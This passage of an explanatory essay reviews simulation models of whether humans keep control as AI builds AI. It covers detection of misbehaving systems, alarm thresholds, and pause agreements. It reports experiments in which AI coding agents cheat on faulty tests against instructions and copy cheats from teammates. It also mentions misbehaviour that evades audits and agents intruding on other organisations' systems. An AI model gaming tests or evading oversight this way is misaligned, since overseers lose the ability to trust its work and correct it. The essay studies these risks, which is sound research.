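A further set of runs uses randomly drawn values for seven of the parameters. In 35% of these runs, the uncooperative share stays below 10% permanently. Among the runs that end above 20%, half have crossed 20% by the time AI labour is ten times human labour. The fastest quarter cross it by the time that ratio reaches 2, about five months after parity, and the slowest quarter cross it only after the ratio passes 200. This spread makes the model nearly useless for setting dates, but the sampled runs do show that the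 slow central run is not typical of the failures.

### Observed misbehaviour as an alarm

Nobody can observe q directly, so developers see only q multiplied by the fraction they detect. In the central run, this observed rate rises from 2.5% to about 8%, slightly more than tripling, while q quintuples. Evasion weakens the signal but does not eliminate it, because most opacity comes from automation and uncooperative systems have to work for a while before they can make detection worse.

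A simple alarm would go off if observed misbehaviour were above today's level when AI labour reaches parity with human labour. Of the sampled runs, 60% of those with misbehaviour at or below today's level end well, compared with 29% of those with misbehaviour above it. If developers wait to check until AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%.

The alarm's error rate can also be worked out from these percentages and the overall 35%. Only about a fifth of runs have a reassuring reading at parity. The alarm would go off then in nearly nine out of ten bad runs, but also in about two-thirds of the good ones. At the later date, it would go off in more than nine out of ten bad runs and about half of the good ones. A government that halted AI development at every alarm would often do so unnecessarily, but one that only stepped up its checks could probably tolerate the error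 rate.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that a run is safe either, because for every good run in the sample there is a bad run whose observed misbehaviour stays indefinitely within two percentage points of the good run's.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter introduction to the model, acknowledges that deception would distort the observations but expects it to affect the underlying rates of leakage and propagation much less. That may be right, but the modellers estimate leakage from those same observations. If developers now detect only 30% of misbehaviour, the bottom of EleutherAI's range, the true share today would be 8.3% instead of 5%. EleutherAI's calibration formula would then put leakage near 0.09, beyond the point at which the central run stops settling.

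Retrospective audits could help estimate how much misbehaviour current audits catch. Suppose today's audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of a model's tasks, and later, better audits of the same model find 3%, then 3.6%, then 3.9%. If the results level off at 4%, today's audit caught half of the misbehaviour. This estimate would only be available later, and only if developers have kept the old model, the tools it used and a fair sample of its work. EleutherAI recommends that they start archiving all of this now.

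### Predictions

The model yields several predictions that future data could contradict:

- Newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same old models.
- Those increases will eventually level off, as long as the auditors test an old model on the kind of work it did in its day.
- Detection will be weakest for the newest models on tasks that AI has only just learned to do.
- A sudden rise in uncooperative behaviour will show up as a temporary hump in the observed rate, because detection worsens only after a lag.
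- Without a change of policy, observed misbehaviour will start to bend upward as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, and researchers will find misbehaviour passing between AI systems.

EleutherAI finds support for the prediction about newer audits. In its model cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic scores older models again with each new version of an audit, and the same model's score tends to rise. This is weak evidence for the simulation model as a whole, because anyone who believes that audits are improving would expect the same rise, with or without two competing pools of labour. Between model cards, Anthropic also changed the AI system that judges the results, so part of the rise may reflect a stricter judge.

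The predicted upward bend is a much better test because it comes from self-propagation, which other theories don't include. But the bend could have other causes, such as AI systems taking on harder tasks on which they are more likely to cheat. This is presumably why the modellers also expect to see transmission between systems.

### Constant rates and no policy response

The model's main limitations all come from parameters, such as leakage, that stay constant when they probably should not. In *AI 2027*, a new generation of AI is suddenly far less cooperative than the one before, which EleutherAI represents as a jump in leakage to 0.9. Keeping the uncooperative share near 10% then takes a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and repair. EleutherAI thinks leakage changes too much in that scenario and too little in its own model.

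Self-propagation would probably change too, even if no individual system did. If half of the uncooperative pool passes on its behaviour well and half badly, the effective half makes up more of the next generation, and the average for the pool rises. Opportunities also vary over time. When leakage and self-propagation fluctuate in the model, the proportion of safe runs falls from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the fluctuations are. A short bad spell can do permanent damage, so good spells don't make up for it.

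The model leaves out policy, so investment in safety does not react to what developers observe, however alarming it is. The hand formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. With k = 0.1 and O = 0.3, the uncooperative share of labour settles at 19%. If developers repair one extra percentage point of misbehaviour for every percentage point of uncooperative labour, the share settles at 12%. If each point of uncooperative labour instead weakens repair by a point, the share rises until all labour is uncooperative. EleutherAI's equations include a milder form of this harmful feedback but none of the helpful feedback, so their design makes them pessimistic in this respect.

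They are too optimistic in another respect, because the model never applies repair to cooperative labour by mistake. It therefore leaves out the harm from false alarms, and more monitoring always looks worthwhile.

### How well uncooperative behaviour propagates

EleutherAI gives two reasons for setting r at 1, which it calls "non-decisive". In the short run, new systems inherit most of their behaviour from old ones, whatever that behaviour is. In the long run, cooperative AI could copy any strategy that helps uncooperative AI spread.

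They also acknowledge that most misbehaviour today does not propagate itself. They still calibrate the model as if every observed case did, because they expect this to become truer over time. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5% instead of 25%, which would turn a failing run into a safe one. Evidence on propagation is therefore especially valuable for this model.

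*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) has since provided some evidence from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and failed correct code. Their instructions forbade them to get around the test, but an honest agent could either accept the failure or report the fault.

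Most of the agents ran on a model that cheated in only 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Once the record showed a cheat that had passed the automatic check, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the proportion of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

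Vaid's experiments show that misbehaviour can spread fast between AI systems that share their work, but they don't test whether successor models inherit it, which is what r represents in EleutherAI's model. Vaid trained no successors, and the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed throughout. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a new problem (70% against 32%), but when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they ended up in training data.

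An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In EleutherAI's equations for repair, blocked work leaves no descendants. If a third of it did, a repaired fraction of 0.3 would act more like 0.2, and the share in the hand-worked case would settle at 29% instead of 19%. The comparison is rough because retraining a system goes well beyond rejecting one piece of its work, but output filters also count as repair in the model.

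A single constant also looks doubtful because copying differs so much between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found close to the reverse, using other model versions and a different set-up. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in 52% to 85% of cases when the examples came from the more persuasive of two sources, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%.

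Hu and colleagues also derive a propagation factor for a chain of agents in which each one learns from examples by the last:

R = nθ/u

Here n is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is how often it passes the check when none is a cheat. Cheating that starts out rare fades if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. With five examples, a 10% chance of copying a lone cheat and an 80% pass rate, R is about 0.6. On harder problems with a pass rate of 30%, R is about 1.7, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. Cheating can therefore fade or grow among the same agents, depending on the work they are given. If AI development moves toward harder problems, r might rise for similar reasons, though this formula, too, describes copying between agents rather than inheritance.

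The closest evidence on whether models inherit traits from earlier models concerns a harmless trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, then repeated the process for ten generations. The first model named owls in every answer, the next generation in 56% and the tenth in 21%. After the initial drop, the trait faded very slowly even though it passed only through numbers, with each generation keeping on average about 90% of the previous rate.

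These figures come from three chains, and Vo and colleagues selected two of them because their data suited the experiment. Every generation started from the same original model. A company may instead build its next model on the last one, which could preserve a trait better. A preference for owls also cannot promote itself, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour that can.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) question the constant on theoretical grounds. In their model, AI that helps people spends resources on helping and so reproduces more slowly in normal times. But AI systems with the same design can all fail at once, and people may then choose to restore the ones that have served them well. This protection can let helpful AI win in the long run, provided that people correctly judge which systems are helpful and AI still needs people to recover.

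Put loosely in EleutherAI's terms, r would be below 1 while people decide which systems survive, and would rise as AI learns to maintain itself. A run could look safe for years and then become unsafe without any increase in leakage. Lo and Zhao also find that severe penalties can backfire when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly, by favouring systems that only appear to comply. In EleutherAI's model, stronger repair never backfires. Both results are theoretical, and nobody has measured r for any real AI system.

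## Joining the parts in one simulation

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* includes both politics and growing AI capability, whereas EleutherAI's model leaves out politics and few models of politics include capability growth. Will Petillo and three colleagues built it at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and published it in June 2026. According to the programme's project list, *AI Safety Camp 11*, the project originally aimed to map routes to an international treaty that pauses AI development and to offer strategic insights to the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. The plan did not assume that a treaty was the best policy.

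### Three layers and four loops

The model has three nested layers. The reality layer contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. The perception layer contains AI's present and future harms. The response layer contains activism, industry lobbying and public concern, which shape domestic and international regulation. This regulation then limits capability growth in the reality layer.

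Four feedback loops connect these layers:

- Capability reinforces itself, because each advance provides better tools for the next one and attracts investment.
- More capable AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, which increases people's capacity for control. The same advances also make greater demands on that capacity.
- Growing capability imposes costs on society now and raises the risk of losing control later. Both create public grievance, which leads to regulation.
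- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and companies with a stake in AI obstruct it.

The model's 0-to-1 capability scale ends at full artificial general intelligence, where the team says many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The model can therefore describe only the approach to that level.

There are many steps between an AI advance and a law, and each one takes time and loses some of the pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five steps and each passes on 70% of the pressure after six months. Then 17% of the original pressure arrives after two and a half years. If one step instead passed on everything immediately, 24% would arrive after two years. The team therefore thinks a transparency law that restricts nothing could still matter if it helps governments respond faster to the next incident. The team also looks for steps that amplify the pressure,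 as when the public overreacts or politicians do more than voters demand.

### When restraint stops growth

A smaller model by the same team isolates the contest between growth and restraint. The simplest equations that behave as the team describes are

dK/dt = a(K − L)

dL/dt = b(K − L)

K is a capacity that reinforces itself, such as AI capability, and L is whatever limits it, such as regulation. The rate a sets how fast capacity accelerates, and b sets how fast the gap between capacity and its limits turns into new restraint. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap, K − L, grows at the rate a − b. Capacity therefore grows exponentially if b is smaller than a, grows in a straight line if they are equal, and levels off if b is larger. The team found that its other variables change only the curve's timing and level, not its shape.

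Capacity can become dangerous before it levels off. With K = 1, L = 0 and a = 0.5 per year at the start, it levels off at 2 if b is 1, at 6 if b is 0.6, and at 51 if b is 0.51. If people lost control at a capacity of 5, they would lose it in the second and third runs, even though growth stops in all three.

The condition also assumes that restraint is permanent. If 5% of it lapsed every year, for example because companies lobbied for exemptions, capacity would never level off, however large b was. With b = 1, capacity would eventually grow by about 4% a year. Keeping capacity level would require new restraint to replace what lapses, but in these equations new restraint appears only while the gap is open.

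The team has not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters systematically, because it lacked time and suitable tools. Nobody therefore knows which results of the full model depend on particular parameter values. The team also treated implausible output as a reason to reconsider the model's logic. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it means plausible output is little evidence that the model is right. The team values the diagram more than the output, which partly answers the charge of false precision.

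### A five-year example

A model with four stocks is small enough to check by hand. All the numbers in this one are invented for illustration. Capability C and oversight capacity R start at 1, trust T starts at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and excess unemployment x, in percentage points above the normal rate, starts at 0. With g for the year's growth rate of capability, the equations are

next C = C × (1 + g)

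next x = 0.75x + 4g

next T = T − 0.02x

The right-hand sides use the values of C, x and T at the start of the year. When capability grows by 50% (g = 0.5), AI adds two points of unemployment, while a quarter of the existing excess disappears as people find work. Each point of excess unemployment lowers trust by 0.02 a year.

The two versions of the model differ only in the effect of trust. In version A, people who trust regulators give them money and authority, so oversight capacity grows by 0.8T a year, while capability always grows by 50%.

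| Year | Capability C | Excess unemployment x | Trust T | Oversight R | Control margin R/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 2.19 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 3.17 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 5.5 | 0.40 | 4.42 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 6.1 | 0.29 | 5.82 | 0.77 |

In version B, distrust slows the growth of AI capability because people who distrust AI firms buy less from them and vote for limits. Capability grows by 0.5 − (0.6 − T) a year, while oversight capacity always grows by 48%.

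| Year | Capability C | Excess unemployment x | Trust T | Oversight R | Control margin R/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 2.19 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 4.5 | 0.49 | 3.24 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4.57 | 4.9 | 0.40 | 4.80 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5.94 | 4.9 | 0.30 | 7.10 | 1.20 |

Trust falls to about 0.3 in both versions, but oversight loses ground in version A and gains it in version B. The two runs are identical for the first two years, so no one could tell from those years' data which version was right. If trust affected neither oversight nor capability, the margin would end at 0.94.

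Labour-market policy makes much less difference. If people found work twice as fast (0.5x in place of 0.75x), the margin in version A would end at 0.79 instead of 0.77. In version B, it would end at 1.16 instead of 1.20, because a more contented public would do less to slow AI. As long as AI raises unemployment and unemployment lowers trust, no change to the unemployment equation can raise the margin above 0.94 in version A or lower it below 0.94 in version B.

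Some other parameters matter more. If oversight grew by T a year instead of 0.8T, the margin in version A would end at 1.10. But oversight would then initially grow by 60% a year, faster than capability, so much of the improvement is built into the new growth rate.

Both effects of trust probably operate in a real society, since people can distrust AI firms and regulators at the same time. If both apply in the example, the margin dips to 0.97 and ends at 0.98. Each 0.01 loss of trust then slows the growth of oversight by 0.8 percentage points and the growth of capability by one point, so the two effects nearly cancel. The direction of the result depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either one.

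The equations should not run for much longer than five years, because nothing in them restores trust. Trust falls below zero by year eight in version A, and capability starts to shrink in year nine in version B.

In version A, a one-off increase in oversight delays the point at which the margin falls below 1 but does not stop the decline. Even if oversight capacity were twice as large from the start, the margin would fall below 1 in year seven. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) derives a similar result for people who review AI output: hiring more reviewers or giving them better tools only postpones the overload unless their capacity grows at the same compound rate as the work. If reviewers can handle twice the present load and the load grows by 50% a year, they fall behind after 1.7 years. Doubling their capacity again adds another 1.7 years. Halving the load's growth rate extends the remaining time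 by about 80%, however much is left.

### Delays

The example assumes that trust affects oversight or capability within a year. The next table shows how the final margin changes when this effect takes longer or when incidents damage trust.

| Change to the example | Version A: trust funds oversight | Version B: distrust slows AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Trust takes effect one year later | 0.86 | 1.04 |
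| Trust takes effect two years later | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Scandal lowers trust by 0.1 at the end of year one | 0.61 | 1.57 |
| Falling behind on oversight also lowers trust | 0.75 | 1.21 |

Delay helps in version A because regulators' budgets keep growing in response to earlier public trust, even after that trust has been lost. In version B, the delay leaves AI unrestrained for longer. With a two-year delay, version B still reaches a margin of 1.17 by year seven, but capability is then 13 times its starting value. Without the delay, the margin reaches 1.20 when capability is only six times its starting value. If some level of capability is dangerous whatever the margin, the delay does more harm than the margin indicates.

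A long delay can also prevent restraint from working at all. Suppose that new restraint in the equations for K and L responds to the gap as it was some time ago. With a = 0.5 a year, capacity levels off only if the delay is shorter than 1.8 years when b is 0.6, or 1.2 years when b is 1. The limit is shorter for a larger b because a stronger response overshoots more. For any b, the limit is below 1/a, which is two years here. With a longer delay, restraint arrives late, overshoots and then lapses, and capacity rebounds to a higher level each time. If capacity doubled every five months, the limit would be at most about seven months, and few legislatures can act within that time.

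*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation of 240 agents and an institution that represses them. Delay alone destabilised an otherwise stable population. A more gradual response let the system withstand longer delays, but delay could still destabilise it. Agents with fixed behaviour stayed stable because they did not react to the institution, but AI companies and voters do react. A regulator that relied on the same outdated information prevented runaway growth, but the system kept cycling. Governments might tolerate longer delays if they acted on forecasts instead of past harm, though they would then sometimes restrain AI for dangers that never appeared.

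Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a slow response does not always mean a loss of control, because existing restrictions may already cover the change to the AI system.

Delays inside AI research also slow capability growth. Li and colleagues prove that if AI's contribution to research depends on its capability some fixed time earlier, capability stays finite at every date, however short the delay. Growth can still be very fast. When λ (the return to research effort) exceeds β (how fast research gets harder), the logarithm of capability eventually rises by a factor of λ/β in each period of delay. With the earlier estimates of 1.40 and 1.01 and a one-year delay, capability would grow from 100 to about 600 after one year, 7,000 after two and 200,000 after three, ignoring constants. The joined example limits capability growth to 50% a year or less, which makes oversight much easier.

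### Sudden incidents

A scandal that lowers trust by 0.1 at the end of year one worsens the final margin in version A and improves it in version B. Both effects are large partly because trust never recovers in the example, whereas it can in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*.

Incidents may also become more likely when oversight falls behind. The last row of the table includes this effect by lowering trust an extra 0.02 a year for every 0.1 the margin is below 1. In version A, this creates a reinforcing loop, because weak oversight reduces trust, which weakens oversight further. In version B, it creates a balancing loop, because the lost trust slows AI. Neither loop has much effect within five years, since the margin starts at 1 and takes time to fall.

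In real incidents in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics attribute many of the year's incidents to the companies' own security lapses. People who accept that explanation may turn against the firms, as in version B. Others may blame the government for failing to prevent the intrusions. If they lose trust in regulators, the effect would be the same as in version A.

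Polls cannot yet show how much the incidents changed opinion. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. In January, 59% of registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly, and in October, 71% told The Economist and YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. The higher figure may not reflect a rise in concern, because the pollsters and the wording differed. Wording matters a lot. In September, two polls about a week apart found 55% and 77% in favour of slowing or stopping, and the question that got 77% added "until their safety can be evaluated".

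### Rivalry between states

Version B works only if the government lets public distrust slow AI. In the United States, Amodei and others in the industry called for a slower pace, and most of the public agreed, but the Trump administration refused. The president cited competition with China, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". If rivalry made a government ignore public distrust entirely, capability in version B would grow by 50% a year and the margin would end at 0.94 instead of 1.20. If the race also drew staff away from checking AI, so that oversight grew by only 40% a year, the margin would end at 0.71.

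*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. In the AI Safety Camp model's terms, secrecy would weaken the link between reality and perception, so even people willing to act might not know they had reason to.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players did not choose unsafe development significantly less often at 90% than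 at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to make an unsafe choice when they were behind or after their opponent had made one.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed. The effect of being behind is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, but the opponent's influence is more robust. If governments behave similarly, a joined model needs another reinforcing loop, in which each country's neglect of safety encourages the other's. Governments have advisers, treaties and far more to lose than players in an experiment, so the effect may differ in size for them.

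Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens when only one country slows down. A leader and a follower both go through the dangerous period of Gan's earlier model, 18 months at full speed. The follower starts six months behind and advances at a speed of

p + δG

where p is its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month with ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. At a constant p, it takes ln(1 + δG/p)/δ months. In Gan's calibration, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

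The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. Other ways of slowing down can backfire, as the probabilities of a global catastrophe show:

| Policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader goes slowly throughout, with more safety research | 41% | 86% |
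| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses older AI models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

Capping monthly risk lowers the danger posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global danger because it slows the leader most near the end. The follower draws close when capability is highest, and both countries' systems are dangerous at once. Requiring researchers to use older models, as in the waiting period Anthropic is trying out, has the same problem. A safety rule that improves the margin in a model of one country can therefore increase the global danger.

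The columns differ so much because Gan's more hopeful results depend on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI, for example through some defensive intervention. The model does not include a mechanism for this. The probabilities also depend on the 75% risk carried over from Gan's earlier model. Here, that risk applies to a single unrestrained country.

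### How long a pause agreement can last

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each could gain by continuing in secret. Gan calculates how much monitoring would deter them. In the illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. If the other country detects the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. With a detection probability of d, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2d, which falls to the payoff from cooperating when d is about 32%.

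Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster and leaves less time for detection. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring therefore has to intensify to keep the detection probability at 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from avoiding the race and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, monitoring reaches this limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

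Response delays shorten this window. If a country needs one month to restart its programme after detecting a secret advance, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to month 25.5, because a safer pause gives both countries more to lose by cheating.

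An agreement is harder to sustain when the leader and follower have equal research capacity. If the follower were six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the standard cost of monitoring.

These dates are sensitive to the payoffs, which Gan chose without data. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the simulation itself, the agreement is viable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible.

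Gan's calculation also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a strategic defeat. That would be right if a country could use a brief lead to disable its rival. But if only finishing first mattered, then under Gan's numbers the leader would win in month 39.6, even if the follower secretly advanced from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waited until the end of it.

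## How far the models can be tested

Modellers have to test these simulations indirectly. Weather forecasters can check a model against thousands of past days, but loss of control over AI has no such record, and a permanent loss could happen only once. Modellers can still check whether a model is internally consistent, whether it reproduces past data, whether it predicts data that nobody had when they built it, and whether its results hold under other parameter values and equations.

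### What each test can catch

Internal consistency is the easiest thing to test because it needs no data, though a consistent model can still be wrong about the world. Numbers of people should stay above zero, shares of income should add up to one, and halving the time step should barely change the results. Some published models fail such tests. Payments in Stiefenhofer's Cobb-Douglas run would exceed the economy's output, and *The enrichment paradox* gives a recovery time more than twenty times as long as its own equation does.

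A fit to past data is a weak test because the modeller has already seen the data. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper, and the date has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

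It is harder to predict new data by luck, provided that modellers publish the prediction first and say what would count against it, as EleutherAI does. Even then, a failed prediction can be hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project describes an older model by Tom Davidson that predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated inputs the model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. The error is evidence that the original inputs were wrong, but it does not test the model's equations.

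Modellers test robustness to parameters by varying them. METR found one parameter in the AI Futures Model that could move the date of full coding automation by two decades. Li and colleagues draw the ratio λ/β, which determines whether capability explodes, from a distribution that matches one published 90% interval (0.73 to 2.09). Capability explodes in 74% of cases. Among these, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% more than ten. The average wait is infinite because the wait grows without limit as the ratio falls towards 1, so a single "expected date" would be meaningless even if everyone accepted the equation.

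The most important test is whether a model's results hold under different equations. It has no standard procedure, since nobody can list all the equations a modeller might have chosen. Ray tried four extra links, and two of them turned collapse into recovery. Jedlička's complaint that public resistance is missing is also about model structure. Climate scientists have separate teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. AI modellers could do the same, but the comparison would be less informative where one model borrows its structure from another, as METR's eight-parameter model does.

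### Telling an explosion from steady growth

A model's fit to data is especially weak evidence early in a period of growth. In the earlier run with e = 0.5, capability reaches infinity at year four. Suppose a modeller sees only the first year of that run and fits an ordinary exponential through the first and last points. The two curves never differ by more than about 2% during that year, and few measures of AI capability are that accurate. By year two the explosive run is 27% higher than the exponential. At year four the exponential predicts a capability of 10.

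Li and colleagues use their model of randomly timed improvements to calculate how much data an observer needs to tell steady growth from explosive growth. Under steady growth, the average wait between improvements stays constant. Under explosive growth, it shrinks by a fixed proportion after each improvement. They assume that the observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and exactly how fast an explosion would accelerate, and makes one decision, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either kind of growth for the other.

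The table uses their illustrative values, in which capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The third column follows from the first two.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Rise in capability by then | Average time to the decision | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
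| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Small improvements give earlier warning of an explosion because there are more of them to count. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate by ℓ, the evidence from n improvements grows roughly as ℓ²n³, so the number needed to detect an explosion is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). If the improvements are half as large, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many, but they arrive twice as often. If AI advances mainly through a few large breakthroughs, statistical proof of an explosion would come with little time left to act on it.

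Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of improvements is enough to rule it out, because a slight acceleration looks the same as none. Testing after every improvement also raises the chance of a false alarm.

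These limits matter for any response that takes time to prepare. If each improvement is a doubling, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if preparation starts while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the illustrative run, that wait is 4.5 months at the start, so even a response begun on the first day has only an 86% chance. A government that waited for proof would have less than two months left on average. It would do better to prepare in advance and act on weaker evidence, although this would lead to some false alarms. It should also tie the trigger to the current doubling time rather than a calendar date, because in this model the uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks as a proportion of that time.

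These calculations treat the moment when capability becomes infinite as the deadline. Capability would become dangerous earlier, so the useful warning time is shorter than the times in the last column of the table.

### An alarm in practice

The closest real case is METR's investigation of Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated a twofold speed-up, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted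 in several ways.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review in November, 16 weeks after that date.

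A separate threshold in Anthropic's safety policy covers "dramatically accelerated progress". It is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that the company already had. So even a threshold written in advance, with privileged access to the data, did not give a clear warning.

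### World3 after fifty years

The best-known test of this kind of simulation has run since 1972, when Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*. Their system dynamics model, World3, links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century. Extracting the remaining resources then takes more and more capital, and industrial output, food and population fall. If the model starts with twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead.

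Graham Turner compared World3 with data from 1970 to 2000 in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008) and found that the standard run matched best. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) and found that two other runs matched best. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

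Herrington could not say which of the two scenarios the world was following, because they diverge clearly only from about 2020. Nearly fifty years of data had mostly tested the growth phase, and simply extending the trends of 1972 would also have predicted much of that correctly. The comparisons also use stand-ins for some of the stocks, such as carbon dioxide for pollution, since nobody measures "persistent pollution" as World3 defines it. World3's record is better than its reputation suggests, but it provides little evidence about the collapse.

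Critics attacked the equations from the start. The economist William Nordhaus titled his 1973 review of World2, Jay Forrester's predecessor model, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, argued that the result depended on pessimistic assumptions about technology. When the group let resource supply and pollution control keep improving by a percent or two a year, the collapse disappeared. The original team had also tried technological improvements, but mostly as one-off changes, which only delayed the collapse.

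The dispute is about whether technology can improve exponentially for as long as the economy grows exponentially. Neither a good fit to the growth phase nor better parameters can settle it. Models of AI oversight have the same weakness, because whether oversight keeps pace with AI capability depends on how fast each grows, and early data barely constrain either.

### The record of *AI 2027*

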